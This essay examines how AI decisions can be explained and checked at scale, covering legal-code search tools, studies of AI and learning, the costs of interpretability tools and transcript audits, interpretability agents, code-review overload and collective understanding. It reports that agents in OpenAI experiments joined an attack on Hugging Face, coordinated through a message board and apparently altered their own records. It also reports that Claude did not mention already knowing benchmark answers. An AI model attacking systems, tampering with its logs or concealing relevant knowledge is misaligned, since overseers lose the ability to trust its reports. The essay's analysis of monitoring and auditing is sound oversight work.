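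The 92% is a little high. The researchers rechecked only the cases where STARA disagreed with the lawyers. This could raise its score but not lower it, because questions that both got wrong still counted as correct. They didn't correct the commercial products' scores in the same way, but doing so probably wouldn't have raised Westlaw AI's score much. In a sample of 47 of its apparent errors, only 5 turned out to be right.

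The wrong answers often came from passages on a related subject. When asked whether a state could deduct food-stamp debts from unemployment benefits, Westlaw AI cited laws about deducting child support. STARA made a similar mistake for Michigan, where it treated permission to share information about food stamps as permission to deduct the debts. On a set of 24 questions, half of Lexis+ AI's answers changed when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all fifty.

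A lawyer can catch a false "yes" fairly quickly by reading the passage it cites, but a false "no" leaves her no passage to check. STARA missed 69 provisions, apparently in many cases because the keyword filter had removed them before they reached the language model.

Governments have begun to use such searches to find rules they could drop. San Francisco's city attorney, for example, worked with the Stanford team to look for outdated reporting requirements in the city's laws. In federal law, STARA found hundreds of provisions missing from the best human-made lists, including some in which Congress had ordered agencies to write reports.

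Finding a rule is much easier than showing that it is redundant. Michigan's code still contains a formula for benefit years that began before October 2000. The formula could still matter in a dispute over an old payment, and another law might refer to it, even though it looks safe to delete. None of the accuracy figures above measure how well AI judges whether a rule is redundant.

### Why running a program settles more than reading a rule

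An explanation of the fee program is easy to test. Anyone who doubts it can run the program on a suspended account and check whether the fee matches the explanation. The result shows what the program does in that case, even if its programmers intended something else.

A statute can't be run like code. Its meaning may depend on a definition in another chapter, on the law's purpose and on what judges decided in earlier cases. A court can settle a question, but that may take years, and it won't rule unless someone sues. Competent lawyers can also read the same words differently. Some parts of an AI tool's answer are still easy to check, such as whether the passage it cites exists, is in force and comes from the right state (STARA cited the wrong state twice).

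Governments turn many rules into software. Running it shows how an agency applies a rule, but the agency may be wrong. Suppose a state's law lets people keep an overpayment that the agency caused, but the agency's old COBOL program demands the money back from everyone. Engineers who write tests from the program's current behaviour will record that demand as the correct result, and a perfect translation of the program will still demand the money. Someone has to compare the program with the law to notice the problem.

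### What people learn when AI does the explaining

Checking explanations takes people who know the subject, so it matters whether those who rely on AI still learn it. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026), 20 computer science students read short Java programs, using Google's Gemini for half of the programs, then answered questions without it. Comprehension was no better with AI, though scores were so high in both cases that there was little room to improve. While they worked, the students also pressed a button each time a device buzzed on their arm or shoulder, which happened every few seconds. They took 11.2% longer to respond when they had AI, which is a standard sign of mental effort, but they didn't rate the work as harder.

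Old code is usually longer and less tidy. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) gave 15 graduate students an unfamiliar program of 3,818 lines and asked them to add features. With GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, the students worked faster and passed more tests, but they didn't understand the program better. They always used Copilot second, after half an hour in the code, so practice should have raised their scores with it, although tiredness may have lowered them.

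*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of a loss. In the study, 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar set of programming tools, and some were randomly given an AI assistant. Those with the assistant scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards and didn't finish significantly faster. The study has links to Anthropic, which sells such assistants and had no obvious reason to want this result. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations or asked it conceptual questions scored far better than those who had it do the work, but they chose their own approach and may have been keener to learn.

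*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found the opposite in a trial where undergraduates studied a new topic and wrote an essay about it. Those with access to AI did better on a later test without it. Some of the gain remained after a week, lasting for students who used AI as a tutor but fading for those who had it write for them. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports a similar split in trials with 1,222 people. AI help made them worse at working alone afterwards, mainly if they had asked for solutions rather than hints.

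Results in law are mixed too. Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* describes a randomised trial with about 100 law students. Those who used AI to synthesise legal sources produced much better work, and they also did better on the next task, a legal analysis without AI. When all the students then used AI to revise, weak drafts often improved, but strong ones sometimes got worse. But in *Law or Flaw* (Shostak, Wintz and Petkovsek, 2026), undergraduates who read an AI summary instead of an extract from a court's decision couldn't answer questions about the case correctly or fully, because the summary left out information they needed.

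Nearly all these people were learning something they could have learned without AI in an hour or so. An undocumented COBOL system is different because the realistic alternative to an AI explanation may be that nobody reads the code. AI will probably add to what people know about such a system, at least at first. The danger comes later, if a bank stops training people to tell a deliberate exemption from a programming mistake. The bank could guard against this by having new programmers predict how the old system will handle an unusual account, run it, and ask AI for an explanation only when their prediction is wrong.

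## What would it cost to explain AI at the scale of a society, and can AI do the work?

A programmer might need half an hour to predict how an old system will treat one unusual account and then check the prediction. A bank whose agents make thousands of decisions a day can't have someone spend half an hour on each. Someone has to pay to build the explanation tools, run them on each decision, and have people read and check the results. Cheaper computing reduces the cost of building and running the tools, but it doesn't reduce the time people need to read and check the results. Developers therefore increasingly use AI to explain the decisions, and then have to check whether its explanations are right.

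### Building the tools

Google DeepMind has published some of the most detailed figures on the resources needed to build interpretability tools. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes more than 400 sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2, a family of small open models. The autoencoders contain over 30 million features in total, though many probably overlap. Building them took more than 20% of the computing that OpenAI used to train GPT-3, a far larger model from 2020. The team also stored about 20 pebibytes (roughly 22 million gigabytes) of activations. Keeping these on disk for weeks was at least ten times cheaper than rerunning the models to regenerate them.

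The successor, Gemma Scope 2, covers Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2025) says that it stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters to build it. The tools therefore have about 37 times as many parameters as the largest model they explain. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, every autoencoder for a base model also has a version adjusted for the chat model built from it, so a developer who retrains a model may have to update its tools too. The team also says there that it has made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. A company could spend heavily on such tools and then find that researchers had moved on to other methods.

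Answering a narrower question costs much less. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), training one autoencoder on a language model took about 24 hours on a single data-centre GPU, or about $50 at an assumed $2 an hour. Full sets of autoencoders are expensive mainly because they cover every layer, before anyone knows which layers will matter.

The cost of building explanation tools also matters less when many people use the same model. Suppose a full set of tools costs $10 million. If the model makes a billion decisions before its developer replaces it, the tools cost one cent per decision. If a bank builds the same tools for its own model and makes 100,000 decisions with it, the tools cost $100 per decision.

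### Running them on every decision

The computation needed to run a tool depends on how much of the model it examines. Lieberum and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate for the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, which has 42 layers. For each token, the model does about one multiplication per parameter, or 9 billion. Based on the storage figures, each recorded activation is a list of about 3,500 numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by one weight, and an autoencoder does this once for every feature.

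| Tool | Multiplications per token | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at one layer | 3,500 | 0.00004% |
| Autoencoder with 16,384 features at one layer | 57 million | 0.6% |
| The same at all 42 layers | 2.4 billion | 27% |
| Autoencoder with 131,072 features at all 42 layers | 19 billion | About 210% |

Gemma Scope covers three places in each layer, which would roughly triple the figures in the last two rows. The estimate leaves out rebuilding the activations, which takes little computing because few features are active at once. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) found that when a program uses this sparsity, finding the active features accounts for much of the computing.

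A monitor is usually a second language model that reads what the first one writes. If it has a tenth as many parameters and reads each token once, it adds about 10% to the computation required. A bank could therefore afford to run probes and a small monitor on every application.

Circuit tracing takes far more work. The autoencoders in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) have 10–20 features active at a time. With 15 active at each of 42 layers, a question of 100 tokens activates about 63,000 features. To draw an attribution graph, a program works backwards through the model from each feature it keeps. If it keeps 5,000, it needs 5,000 backward passes to explain one token of the answer, and each pass takes about as much computation as reading the question. Then a person has to make sense of the graph. That much work is reasonable for a disputed decision or a safety investigation,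 but not for every loan decision.

### What it cost to investigate one incident

The investigation of the attack on Hugging Face gives a rough price for explaining what agents did. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models as analysts, or roughly $300 for each of about 1,300 transcripts. The three investigators also spent six days at OpenAI, a total of 18 person-days, or about seven minutes per transcript.

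Seven minutes is far too little time to read one of the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 250 hours to read a transcript of 5 million tokens, and more than 160 years of full-time work to read 1,300 transcripts of that length.

In the experiments that led to the attack, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Suppose a company wants the same kind of analysis for 30,000 agents, with one transcript each:

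AI cost = 30,000 × ($400,000 / 1,300) ≈ $9.2 million

human time = 30,000 × (18 / 1,300) ≈ 415 person-days

This estimate depends on several assumptions:

- The new transcripts are as long as the old ones, and costs rise in proportion to their number.
- All the credits went on transcripts. Some actually paid for analysing the agents' message board, so the AI cost per transcript may be too high.
- The investigators worked only on site. They also drafted and revised their report elsewhere, so the human time is too low.
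- The new investigators also know roughly what they are looking for. A general search for anything wrong could take much longer.

The estimate also covers only one transcript per agent. If each agent produced a transcript this long every week, a year of analysis would cost about $480 million and require 86 full-time staff. A leading AI developer could conceivably pay that, but few other organisations could.

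Ordinary decisions are much cheaper to explain because their records are shorter. If analyzing 5 million tokens costs $300, analyzing a loan file of 20,000 tokens costs $1.20. At that rate, a million applications a year would cost $1.2 million. A person could also read one of these files in about an hour, so it would be practical for a human investigator to examine the baker's refusal.

### Sampling, screening and falling prices

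A company could analyse only a random sample of transcripts, or use a cheap screening program to choose which ones need a full analysis. The table assumes that screening costs $3 per transcript and flags 2% of them.

| Plan for 30,000 transcripts | Full analyses | AI cost | Person-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse everything | 30,000 | $9.2 million | 415 |
| Analyse a random sample | 300 | $92,000 | 4 |
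| Screen everything, analyse what is flagged | 600 | About $275,000 | 8 |
| Analyse everything after AI prices fall by 90% | 30,000 | $920,000 | 415 |

Sampling works well for common problems. If an analysis that would catch any misconduct finds none in 300 random transcripts, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all its transcripts contain any. The same sample size would be enough for 3 million transcripts. But a single agent set up the main message board that the attackers used, and a sample of 300 from 30,000 would have had a 1% chance of including that agent's transcript.

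Screening can find rare cases if people know what to look for, but OpenAI's first search for transcripts of the attack missed most of the activity. When OpenAI checked a sample of messages that were clearly about attacking Hugging Face, it could trace only about a quarter of them to agents in the transcripts this search had selected. A company that relies on screening should also analyse a random sample of what the screener rejects, to estimate how much the screener misses.

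False alarms also take up human time. Suppose 30 of the 30,000 transcripts contain serious misconduct, and the screener flags 600 transcripts, including 24 of those 30. Then 576 of the flagged transcripts, or 96%, are harmless. Reviewers who keep opening harmless files may stop reading carefully.

Lower AI prices reduce the AI bill but leave the 415 person-days unchanged. At $1,000 a day, people account for about 4% of the total cost now, 31% if AI prices fall by 90%, and 82% if they fall by 99%. Lower prices also encourage companies to run more agents. If prices fall tenfold and a company runs ten times as many agents, its AI bill stays the same but it needs ten times as many person-days.

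### Agents that test their own explanations

Early on, interpretability researchers ran short of time to label features by hand. A person who spent one minute on each of Gemma Scope's 30 million features would need about 250 years of full-time work. Researchers therefore often have language models write the labels. This saves human time, but a label based on a few passages can miss what the passages have in common.

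Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built a system that tests its labels. One agent searches for relevant features. Asked for features related to Spanish, for example, it compares the model's activations on Spanish and other text. Another agent then works in a loop:

1. It proposes several labels for a feature.
2. For each label, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't.
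3. It runs the prompts through the model and scores each label on seven measures.
4. It looks at where the labels did worst and revises them.

One feature's original label was about knowledge of technology and troubleshooting, but the agent tested the feature and found that it responded to informal French in discussions of those subjects. For another feature, "coding snippets and equations" and medical research terms scored about equally well, so the agent reported that the feature seemed to have several meanings.

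Some of the seven measures test prediction. In a detection test, a language model has only the label and must pick out the passages that activate the feature. If 12 of 24 passages activate it and the model picks 10, of which 9 are right, its precision is 90% and its recall is 75%. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) ≈ 0.82

Other measures include a language model's rating of how coherent the explanation is. The system can also strengthen or suppress a feature to see what changes, but by default that test doesn't affect the ranking. A label can therefore rank first by describing when a feature is active, even if it doesn't correctly describe what the feature does.

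Revised labels beat the original for 64% of features when GPT-4o mini wrote them, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But the original competed against up to four revisions, and if all five labels were equally good, one of the revisions would come first 80% of the time by chance. The French example shows that testing can correct a bad label, but the win rates don't measure how often it does.

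### When the explainer has already seen the answers

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent's explanations with those of human researchers, using six published circuit analyses. In the best-known circuit, a small model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". An agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 examined each part of a circuit, designed experiments and described what the part did. Claude then grouped the parts by function, and GPT-5 judged whether the descriptions matched the published ones.

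The agent used its tools 6,382 times, about 14 times per part, and its results looked competitive with the human ones. But the agent's results were no better overall than those of a simpler system, in which Claude received a fixed set of experimental results and answered in a single step. Haklay and colleagues then found several reasons to distrust the comparison.

The published explanations were sometimes doubtful. Researchers had described one attention head as attending to the previous token, but in 150 passages of ordinary text, the head attended most to that token only 42% of the time. An agent that described this head more accurately would have lost marks. The score also didn't depend on how the agent reached its conclusion, so a lucky guess counted as much as a careful series of experiments.

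Claude also knew some of the answers. Without running any experiments, it could list the parts of the "Mary" circuit and what each one did, and GPT-5 showed signs of remembering the circuit too. Claude didn't mention this while working on the task. To find out whether it was using the experiments at all, the researchers mixed the results with shuffled ones:

noisy result = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

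Performance fell substantially once the noise level α rose above 0.7, so Claude wasn't simply reciting what it remembered. At lower noise levels, performance hardly fell, either because Claude could still see the pattern or because it was filling the gaps from memory.

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's predictions. Scores range from −1 to 1, and a higher score means that heads in the same group are more interchangeable. Random groups scored between −0.28 and −0.18, the human researchers' groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and the agent's groups averaged between −0.13 and 0.07. The test can show that an agent has grouped the right heads together, but a well-chosen group with a completely wrong description would score just as well.

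### Who checks the explainer?

If another AI model checks an explanation, someone then has to check that model's judgement. This could go on forever unless one of the checks relies on evidence that doesn't come from an explainer.

In a prediction test, the system being explained supplies the correct answers. An auditor gives a checker the explanation, asks it to predict what a bank's agent will do with 100 new files, and then runs the agent on them. If the checker gets 92 right with the explanation and 80 without it, the explanation has added 12 correct predictions. The checker can be an untrusted AI model, because the auditor can compare its predictions with what the agent did. The auditor should also include files with one fact changed, to test whether the explanation identifies a cause rather than just a pattern. These tests are less useful for rare events, which may not occur in any of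 the new files.

Auditors can estimate how many faults an analyst misses by planting some of their own. Suppose an auditor hides 50 faults in a set of transcripts and an AI analyst finds 40. Its detection rate is about 80%, though with so few cases it could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%. If the analyst also reports 20 real faults, there are probably about 25 in total, so about five remain hidden. This calculation works only if the planted faults are as hard to find as the real ones. METR's analysts found only small and obvious alterations to the agents' records. Planting subtle ones would have shown whether the analysts could find those too.

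Using models from different developers should make shared mistakes less likely, but it doesn't guarantee independence. Haklay and colleagues used an Anthropic model as the researcher and an OpenAI model as the judge, and both seemed to have memorized the same published circuit. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) also found overlap between AI models, using 45 scientists' assessments of reviews of papers from Nature journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers. Some of that overlap may be agreement on real faults, but a third AI reviewer will probably add less than one would expect from a separate report. An AI reviewer and a human overlapped only 5.1% of the time, which is a good reason to use both.

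Human spot checks can catch mistakes that AI checkers share. When AAAI-26, a large AI conference, tried AI reviews, 53.9% of the people surveyed found them useful, but 49.4% said the AI review had overlooked points a human would probably have caught (*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, 2026). An investigator doesn't need to check many claims in an AI-written report. If she checks 60 at random and finds no errors, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the report's claims are wrong. At half an hour per claim, this takes 30 hours. It takes far longer if she has to read days of an agent's work to understand one claim, which is why METR found spot checks so difficult.

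AI can take the place of the person reading an explanation as well as the person giving it. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests that language models could sometimes replace people in tests of explanations that develop through conversation. These tests are very hard to repeat or control when a person's responses help shape the explanation. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) develops tools for AI agents to read. Language models grade these tools, and the paper acknowledges that the grades may not reflect what people would understand. An explanation could therefore score well without helping people understand. To check, researchers would need to give some of the same explanations to people and compare the scores.

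A sensible auditor would combine these checks. AI models could run thousands of prediction tests, while people write the planted errors, choose the cases and inspect a random sample of the results. The regress would then end with observed behaviour and a manageable amount of human work. But people must do that work properly, which is hard to ensure as the volume keeps rising.

### What happened when code reviewers got twice the work

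Software companies have already run into this problem. Programmers propose changes in "pull requests", which colleagues are supposed to review before the company adopts them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company whose technology chief set a target in June 2025 to double adopted pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

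The company roughly met its target by April 2026. Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share that received an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Applying these percentages to the growth in volume gives a rough picture of what happened for every 100 pull requests at the start:

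| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| With some human review | 89 | 211 |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39 | 65 |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more code than before, so they hadn't become lazy. But the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, and the typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. People approved about half of all pull requests without commenting, and the records don't show how carefully they read the code.

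The quality of the code didn't obviously suffer. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed flat or fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. AI review may catch many of the mistakes people used to catch. But He and colleagues point out that these measures can miss defects, outages and hard-to-maintain code. The measures also don't track whether anyone at the company still understands the code.

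This is one company, with no limit on its spending on AI tools and an unusual enthusiasm for them. Yet the same bottleneck has appeared elsewhere. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint inside Anthropic, and that GitHub, where much of the world's software is stored, was handling 275 million code changes a week by mid-2026. It had handled about a billion in all of 2025. The Decoder connects the problem at Anthropic to Amdahl's law, which gives the overall gain from speeding up part of a job:

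overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − p) + p / s]

Here *p* is the share of the original time taken by the part that was sped up, and *s* is how many times faster that part has become. If writing code took 70% of the time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole job becomes 2.7 times faster. Even if writing took no time at all, the job would be only 3.3 times faster, because human review would still take the other 30% of the original time. A company can get past that limit only by reviewing faster or reviewing less, so competition pushes companies to rush or cut the review that keeps people informed.

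He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, as well as for output, and deciding in advance what may go through without human review. A bank could do the same with its loan files. Five reviewers who spend an hour on each file can read about 10,000 a year, or 1% of a million applications. The bank could reserve most of that time for refusals that applicants dispute, and spend the rest on a random sample that no AI system has chosen.

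## Must any one person understand the whole?

A reviewer who reads 2,000 loan files a year will know those cases well, but not the bank's other 998,000 files or those at other banks. Nobody understands every part of a hospital or a power grid either, yet few people conclude that hospitals are beyond human understanding. Perhaps a society full of AI systems could rely on collective understanding, which a group holds together with its records and institutions, though no member holds all of it. Philosophers disagree about whether groups can understand anything, but their examples help show what such a group would need.

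### Relying on other people's reasons

Most people believe that smoking causes lung cancer, though they haven't seen the evidence. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argues that such a belief is rational if we have good reasons to think that someone else has good reasons for it. A doctor's qualifications are evidence that she knows the subject, but they add nothing to the evidence that smoking causes cancer. A chain of trust therefore has to end with somebody who has that evidence.

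Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper from 1983 with 99 authors. About 50 physicists collected the data, and teams then went through some 2.5 million pictures to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how the paper arrived at a given number. Hardwig reduces such cases to a chain of five people:

- A knows *m*, and B knows *n*.
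- C trusts A about *m* and knows that *m* implies *o*.
- D trusts B about *n* and C about *o*, and knows that *n* and *o* together imply *p*.
- E trusts D about *p*.

If this is the only way to establish *p*, nobody has all the evidence for it. Hardwig thinks we must then accept one of two odd conclusions. Either D and E know *p* without having the evidence, or only the five of them as a community know it.

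This dependence has a drawback, because a layperson usually can't tell whether an expert is right. She can ask other experts, but then she depends on them too. Experts can test a biased colleague's arguments, but a layperson can do little more than ask whether the expert has a motive to mislead her.

### Can a group understand?

Understanding why something is true takes more than knowing that it is true. *Group Understanding* (Boyd, 2021) sets out three minimum requirements: having an account of the thing and the reasons for it, getting that account right, and grasping how the reasons support it. The philosopher Alison Hills explains grasping as a set of abilities, such as putting an explanation in your own words and drawing the right conclusion about a similar case.

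Whether a group understands something depends on more than how many of its members do. In one of Boyd's examples, one historian blames the fall of Rome on barbarian invasions and another blames it on corruption, and either cause would have been enough. Each partly understands the fall, but as a pair they can't offer an explanation, because they don't agree on one.

A group may also understand something that none of its members does. Boyd imagines two garages with equally skilled specialists. In the first, the mechanics know what their colleagues can do and rely on them. In the second, they distrust one another and hardly talk. Each garage gets a car with a noise caused by its brakes and wheel alignment together. Both fix the noise, but only the first can tell the owner what caused it, because its brake and alignment specialists discuss what they find. Boyd concludes that a group can grasp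 something if its members rely on one another to reach a shared goal that none could reach alone. In a large laboratory, it is enough for the teams to rely on one another.

Boyd builds on Edwin Hutchins's *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), which describes how the crew of the USS Palau, a navy ship, brought it safely to anchor. Hutchins treated the crew, their charts and their instruments as a single system that navigated the ship, which no one aboard could have done alone. After the gyrocompass failed, the crew settled into an efficient new way of dividing up the arithmetic before any of them recognised it as a solution.

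Ludwig objects in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?* that several agents can solve a problem together without forming an additional group agent. Delarivière (2020) argues in *Collective Understanding* that some groups should count as agents that understand. The car's owner doesn't need to settle this dispute, because she only needs the mechanics to explain together what caused the noise and whether it will come back.

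Boyd's account has a weakness that matters more in practice. When people in a group rely on one another, they can combine what they know, but they also let one another's errors through. The mechanics in the good garage trust one another and don't repeat one another's work, while those in the bad garage constantly double-check. The bad garage is slower, but it is more likely to catch a brake specialist's mistake.

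### Being told and having it explained

Hills and several other philosophers hold that people can pass on knowledge simply by telling someone, but can't pass on understanding that way. Suppose someone learns from an investigator that faulty wiring burned down a house, but has no idea how wiring could start a fire. She knows the cause, but in a sense she doesn't understand why the house burned. If understanding consists of abilities, and people acquire abilities through practice, then hearing a statement can't give someone understanding.

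Hazlett answers in *Understanding and Testimony* that these abilities are more plausibly results of understanding than parts of it. People can also acquire some abilities without practice. The chef Jacques Pépin teaches cooks to judge how well done meat is by comparing it with the muscle at the base of their thumb, and they can do it the first time. Hazlett's best point is that telling is only one way to pass something on. A person who explains uses comparisons and answers questions until the listener can follow.

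The two sides are closer than they seem, because Linda Zagzebski, who doubts that anyone can pass understanding on to someone else, accepts that a good teacher can recreate the conditions that produce it. Both views imply that an organisation can lose understanding even while passing on accurate conclusions. If the supplier tells the bank "no record found", the bank tells the regulator "tax problem" and the regulator tells the baker "lawful refusal", every statement could be defensible, but the baker still couldn't work out what to do next.

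### When a system works and nobody knows why

A group can also act sensibly together without understanding much. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argues that an economy has to use knowledge that is "not given to anyone in its totality". His example is a shortage of tin. Whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal, the price rises, and tens of thousands of people use less tin or switch to substitutes. Perhaps only a handful know the cause, and Hayek thinks it significant that the others don't need to know it.

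Hayek is right that coordinating through prices saves an enormous amount of explaining. He also gives a good reason not to put all the knowledge in one office: statistics lump together things whose differences matter to the people on the spot. But people can coordinate through prices without learning why an outcome occurred, which becomes a problem when the price is wrong or when they want to change its cause.

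Suppose interest rates for bakers double. The increase may correctly reflect that more bakers have been failing to repay, or it may result from the banks' agents misreading a tax form. Bakers will borrow less in either case. Likewise, a customer of the AI sellers that matched prices to the penny would have bought less, just as if the goods had been scarce.

So a society needs understanding as well as coordination, though not everyone needs to understand the same things. Legibility involves four questions: what happened, why, what would change it, and who can change it. The table gives the answers that different people in the bakery case would need.

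| Who is asking | What somebody must be able to tell them |
|---|---|
| The refused baker | What decided her case, what would have reversed it, and whom to contact |
| The bank's engineer | Why the agent misread the reply, and which instruction to change |
| The regulator | Why lending fell at several banks at once, and which rule would restore it |
| A voter | Which institution is responsible, and what the alternatives would do |

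The baker can leave the question about the agent's instructions to the engineer, and the engineer can leave the question about the region's lending to the regulator. But if nobody can answer the regulator's question, what the baker and the engineer know won't make up for it.

### Four conditions for collective understanding

These cases suggest four conditions that a group should meet before anyone relies on its understanding:

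1. **Every part is covered.** For each part, some member has the evidence or can get it from a record and make sense of it. Otherwise, Hardwig's chain of trust ends with nobody.
2. **Someone understands the connections.** Expert knowledge of brakes and expert knowledge of alignment don't explain the noise until somebody puts them together.
3. **The group can find and correct its errors.** Some members must be able to check others' work, and have a reason to do it.
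4. **Outsiders can get answers.** They need explanations that they can question, at a level they can follow.

The second condition comes closest to requiring one person who understands the whole. That person needs to know what each part takes from the others and gives to them, but not how each part works inside, just as a traffic engineer doesn't need to know what each driver is thinking. In a very large system people can divide this work too, with one person responsible for the links between two banks and another for the links between banking and tax. Somebody then has to understand how those areas affect each other, in even less detail.

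### A proof too long for one person

Mathematicians have already tested such an arrangement. A group is a collection of operations, such as the rotations of a cube, that can be combined and undone. All finite groups are built from finite simple groups, much as whole numbers are built from primes. A theorem lists all the finite simple groups as 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions. The largest exception has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements.

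The proof filled more than 10,000 pages in several hundred papers by about 100 authors. Most of them each worked on one part of the problem. Daniel Gorenstein, who had laid out a programme for the whole proof in 1972, kept track of how the parts fitted together, and in the early 1980s he announced that it was complete.

He was wrong, because the part on "quasithin" groups was incomplete. The mathematician responsible for it had written a long manuscript but never finished or published it. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the gap in 2004 with a new proof of over 1,200 pages. For about twenty years, most mathematicians had treated the theorem as proved when one part of it wasn't covered. The second condition held during that time, since a few people understood how the parts fit together, but their understanding didn't guarantee that every part was there.

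The third condition was eventually met. Specialists knew about the gap and repaired it, and the list turned out to be correct. They might not have repaired it if the few people able to do the work had lost interest.

Mathematicians outside the field could always look up the list of finite simple groups and use it. To learn why it was complete, they had to find a specialist, and the number of specialists was shrinking because a problem that seemed solved attracted few students. Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon therefore began to rewrite the proof in one place, aiming for about 5,000 pages. The first volume came out in 1994, two years after Gorenstein's death, and there were ten by 2023. The project depends on people who remember what the original papers were meant to do, and after those people die, readers will have only the text.

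A computer can do some of the checking. In 2012, after six years of work, a team led by Georges Gonthier completed a computer-checked version of an early and important part of the proof. There is no longer a reason to worry about a slip in that part. But a reader who knows that every line passed the check still doesn't know why the result is true, so a group can meet the third condition very well and remain weak on the fourth.

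Mathematics is also a favourable case because the groups stayed the same during the decades people spent explaining them, whereas a bank may replace its agent within a year.

### Why groups fail to combine what they know

A group's members may hold every fact they need between them and still not put the facts together. Suppose four people are choosing between two flats. All four know the same three advantages of the first flat, and each also knows one advantage of the second that nobody else knows. Each person therefore counts three points for the first flat and one for the second. If they pooled their facts, the second would win by four to three. Psychologists call this a hidden profile.

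Anthropic gave problems of this kind to groups of four AI agents, which discussed a choice such as whom to hire and then voted. Over 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents gave the better option a majority about 85% of the time. Groups using the other models did so 17–36% of the time. Four agents voting at random would do so 31% of the time, if a tie doesn't count, so these groups did about as well as chance or worse.

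When one agent had all the facts and decided alone, it was right almost every time. The agents could evidently reason well enough, and failed in groups because they didn't share the decisive facts or didn't believe the member who had them.

People do the same. In 1985, Garold Stasser and William Titus found that groups of students choosing between election candidates mostly discussed what everyone already knew. A 2012 review of 65 studies found that groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to reach the right answer than groups whose members all had full information.

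Telling members to trust one another more would help with the hidden profile, but it would also make them easier to deceive. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent had to choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could in principle work out which scout was lying. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' fell to 62%. Human institutions deal with both problems by making trust conditional. Courts, for example, discount the word of a witness who stands to gain but still protect a lone witness. Agents have few such institutions yet, and most have no reputation to lose.

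Groups can also misjudge how much they know. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then had them write step by step how the devices worked. Afterwards, people rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth.

Knowing that experts exist can make the illusion worse. Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb reported in 2016 that people claimed to understand an invented natural phenomenon better if they had read that scientists could explain it. The effect disappeared when the explanation was secret, which suggests that people were counting knowledge they could get from others as partly their own. That is often reasonable, but it leaves a group open to the mistake the mathematicians made, in which everyone assumes that somebody else has covered a part. A bank that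 wants to know whether its staff understand its lending system should therefore ask them to explain it or predict what it will do, rather than ask whether they understand it.

### If AI holds the understanding

An AI system might meet some of these conditions better than people do. One model could read all of a bank's million files. With access to the supplier's and the other banks' records, it could cover every part of the bakery case. It might also see the connections more easily than a committee would, judging by how well single agents did when given all the facts. Those agents were solving small puzzles with two options, though.

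Whether such a system would really understand anything is a separate debate. Chen, Grimm and colleagues note in *Machine understanding* that people already use evidence about what AI systems understand to argue about whether those systems are safe. A regulator may only need to test the system for the abilities on Hills's list. If it can explain why lending fell in one region and correctly predict what will happen in a similar one, she has a reason to rely on it, whether or not philosophers call that understanding.

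The third condition is the hardest to meet. Hardwig's layperson can rely on experts partly because experts can expose one another's errors or dishonesty. If every expert on a region's lending is an AI system, all people are laypersons, and checking one system with another requires trusting the second. People can avoid this for individual loans by testing the system's predictions, but regional credit shortages are too rare to allow many such tests. To understand these shortages, some people need to know the connections between the parts well enough to argue with the AI as colleagues would. If one model covers every part, it may also make the same mistake in all of them, with no specialist to notice.

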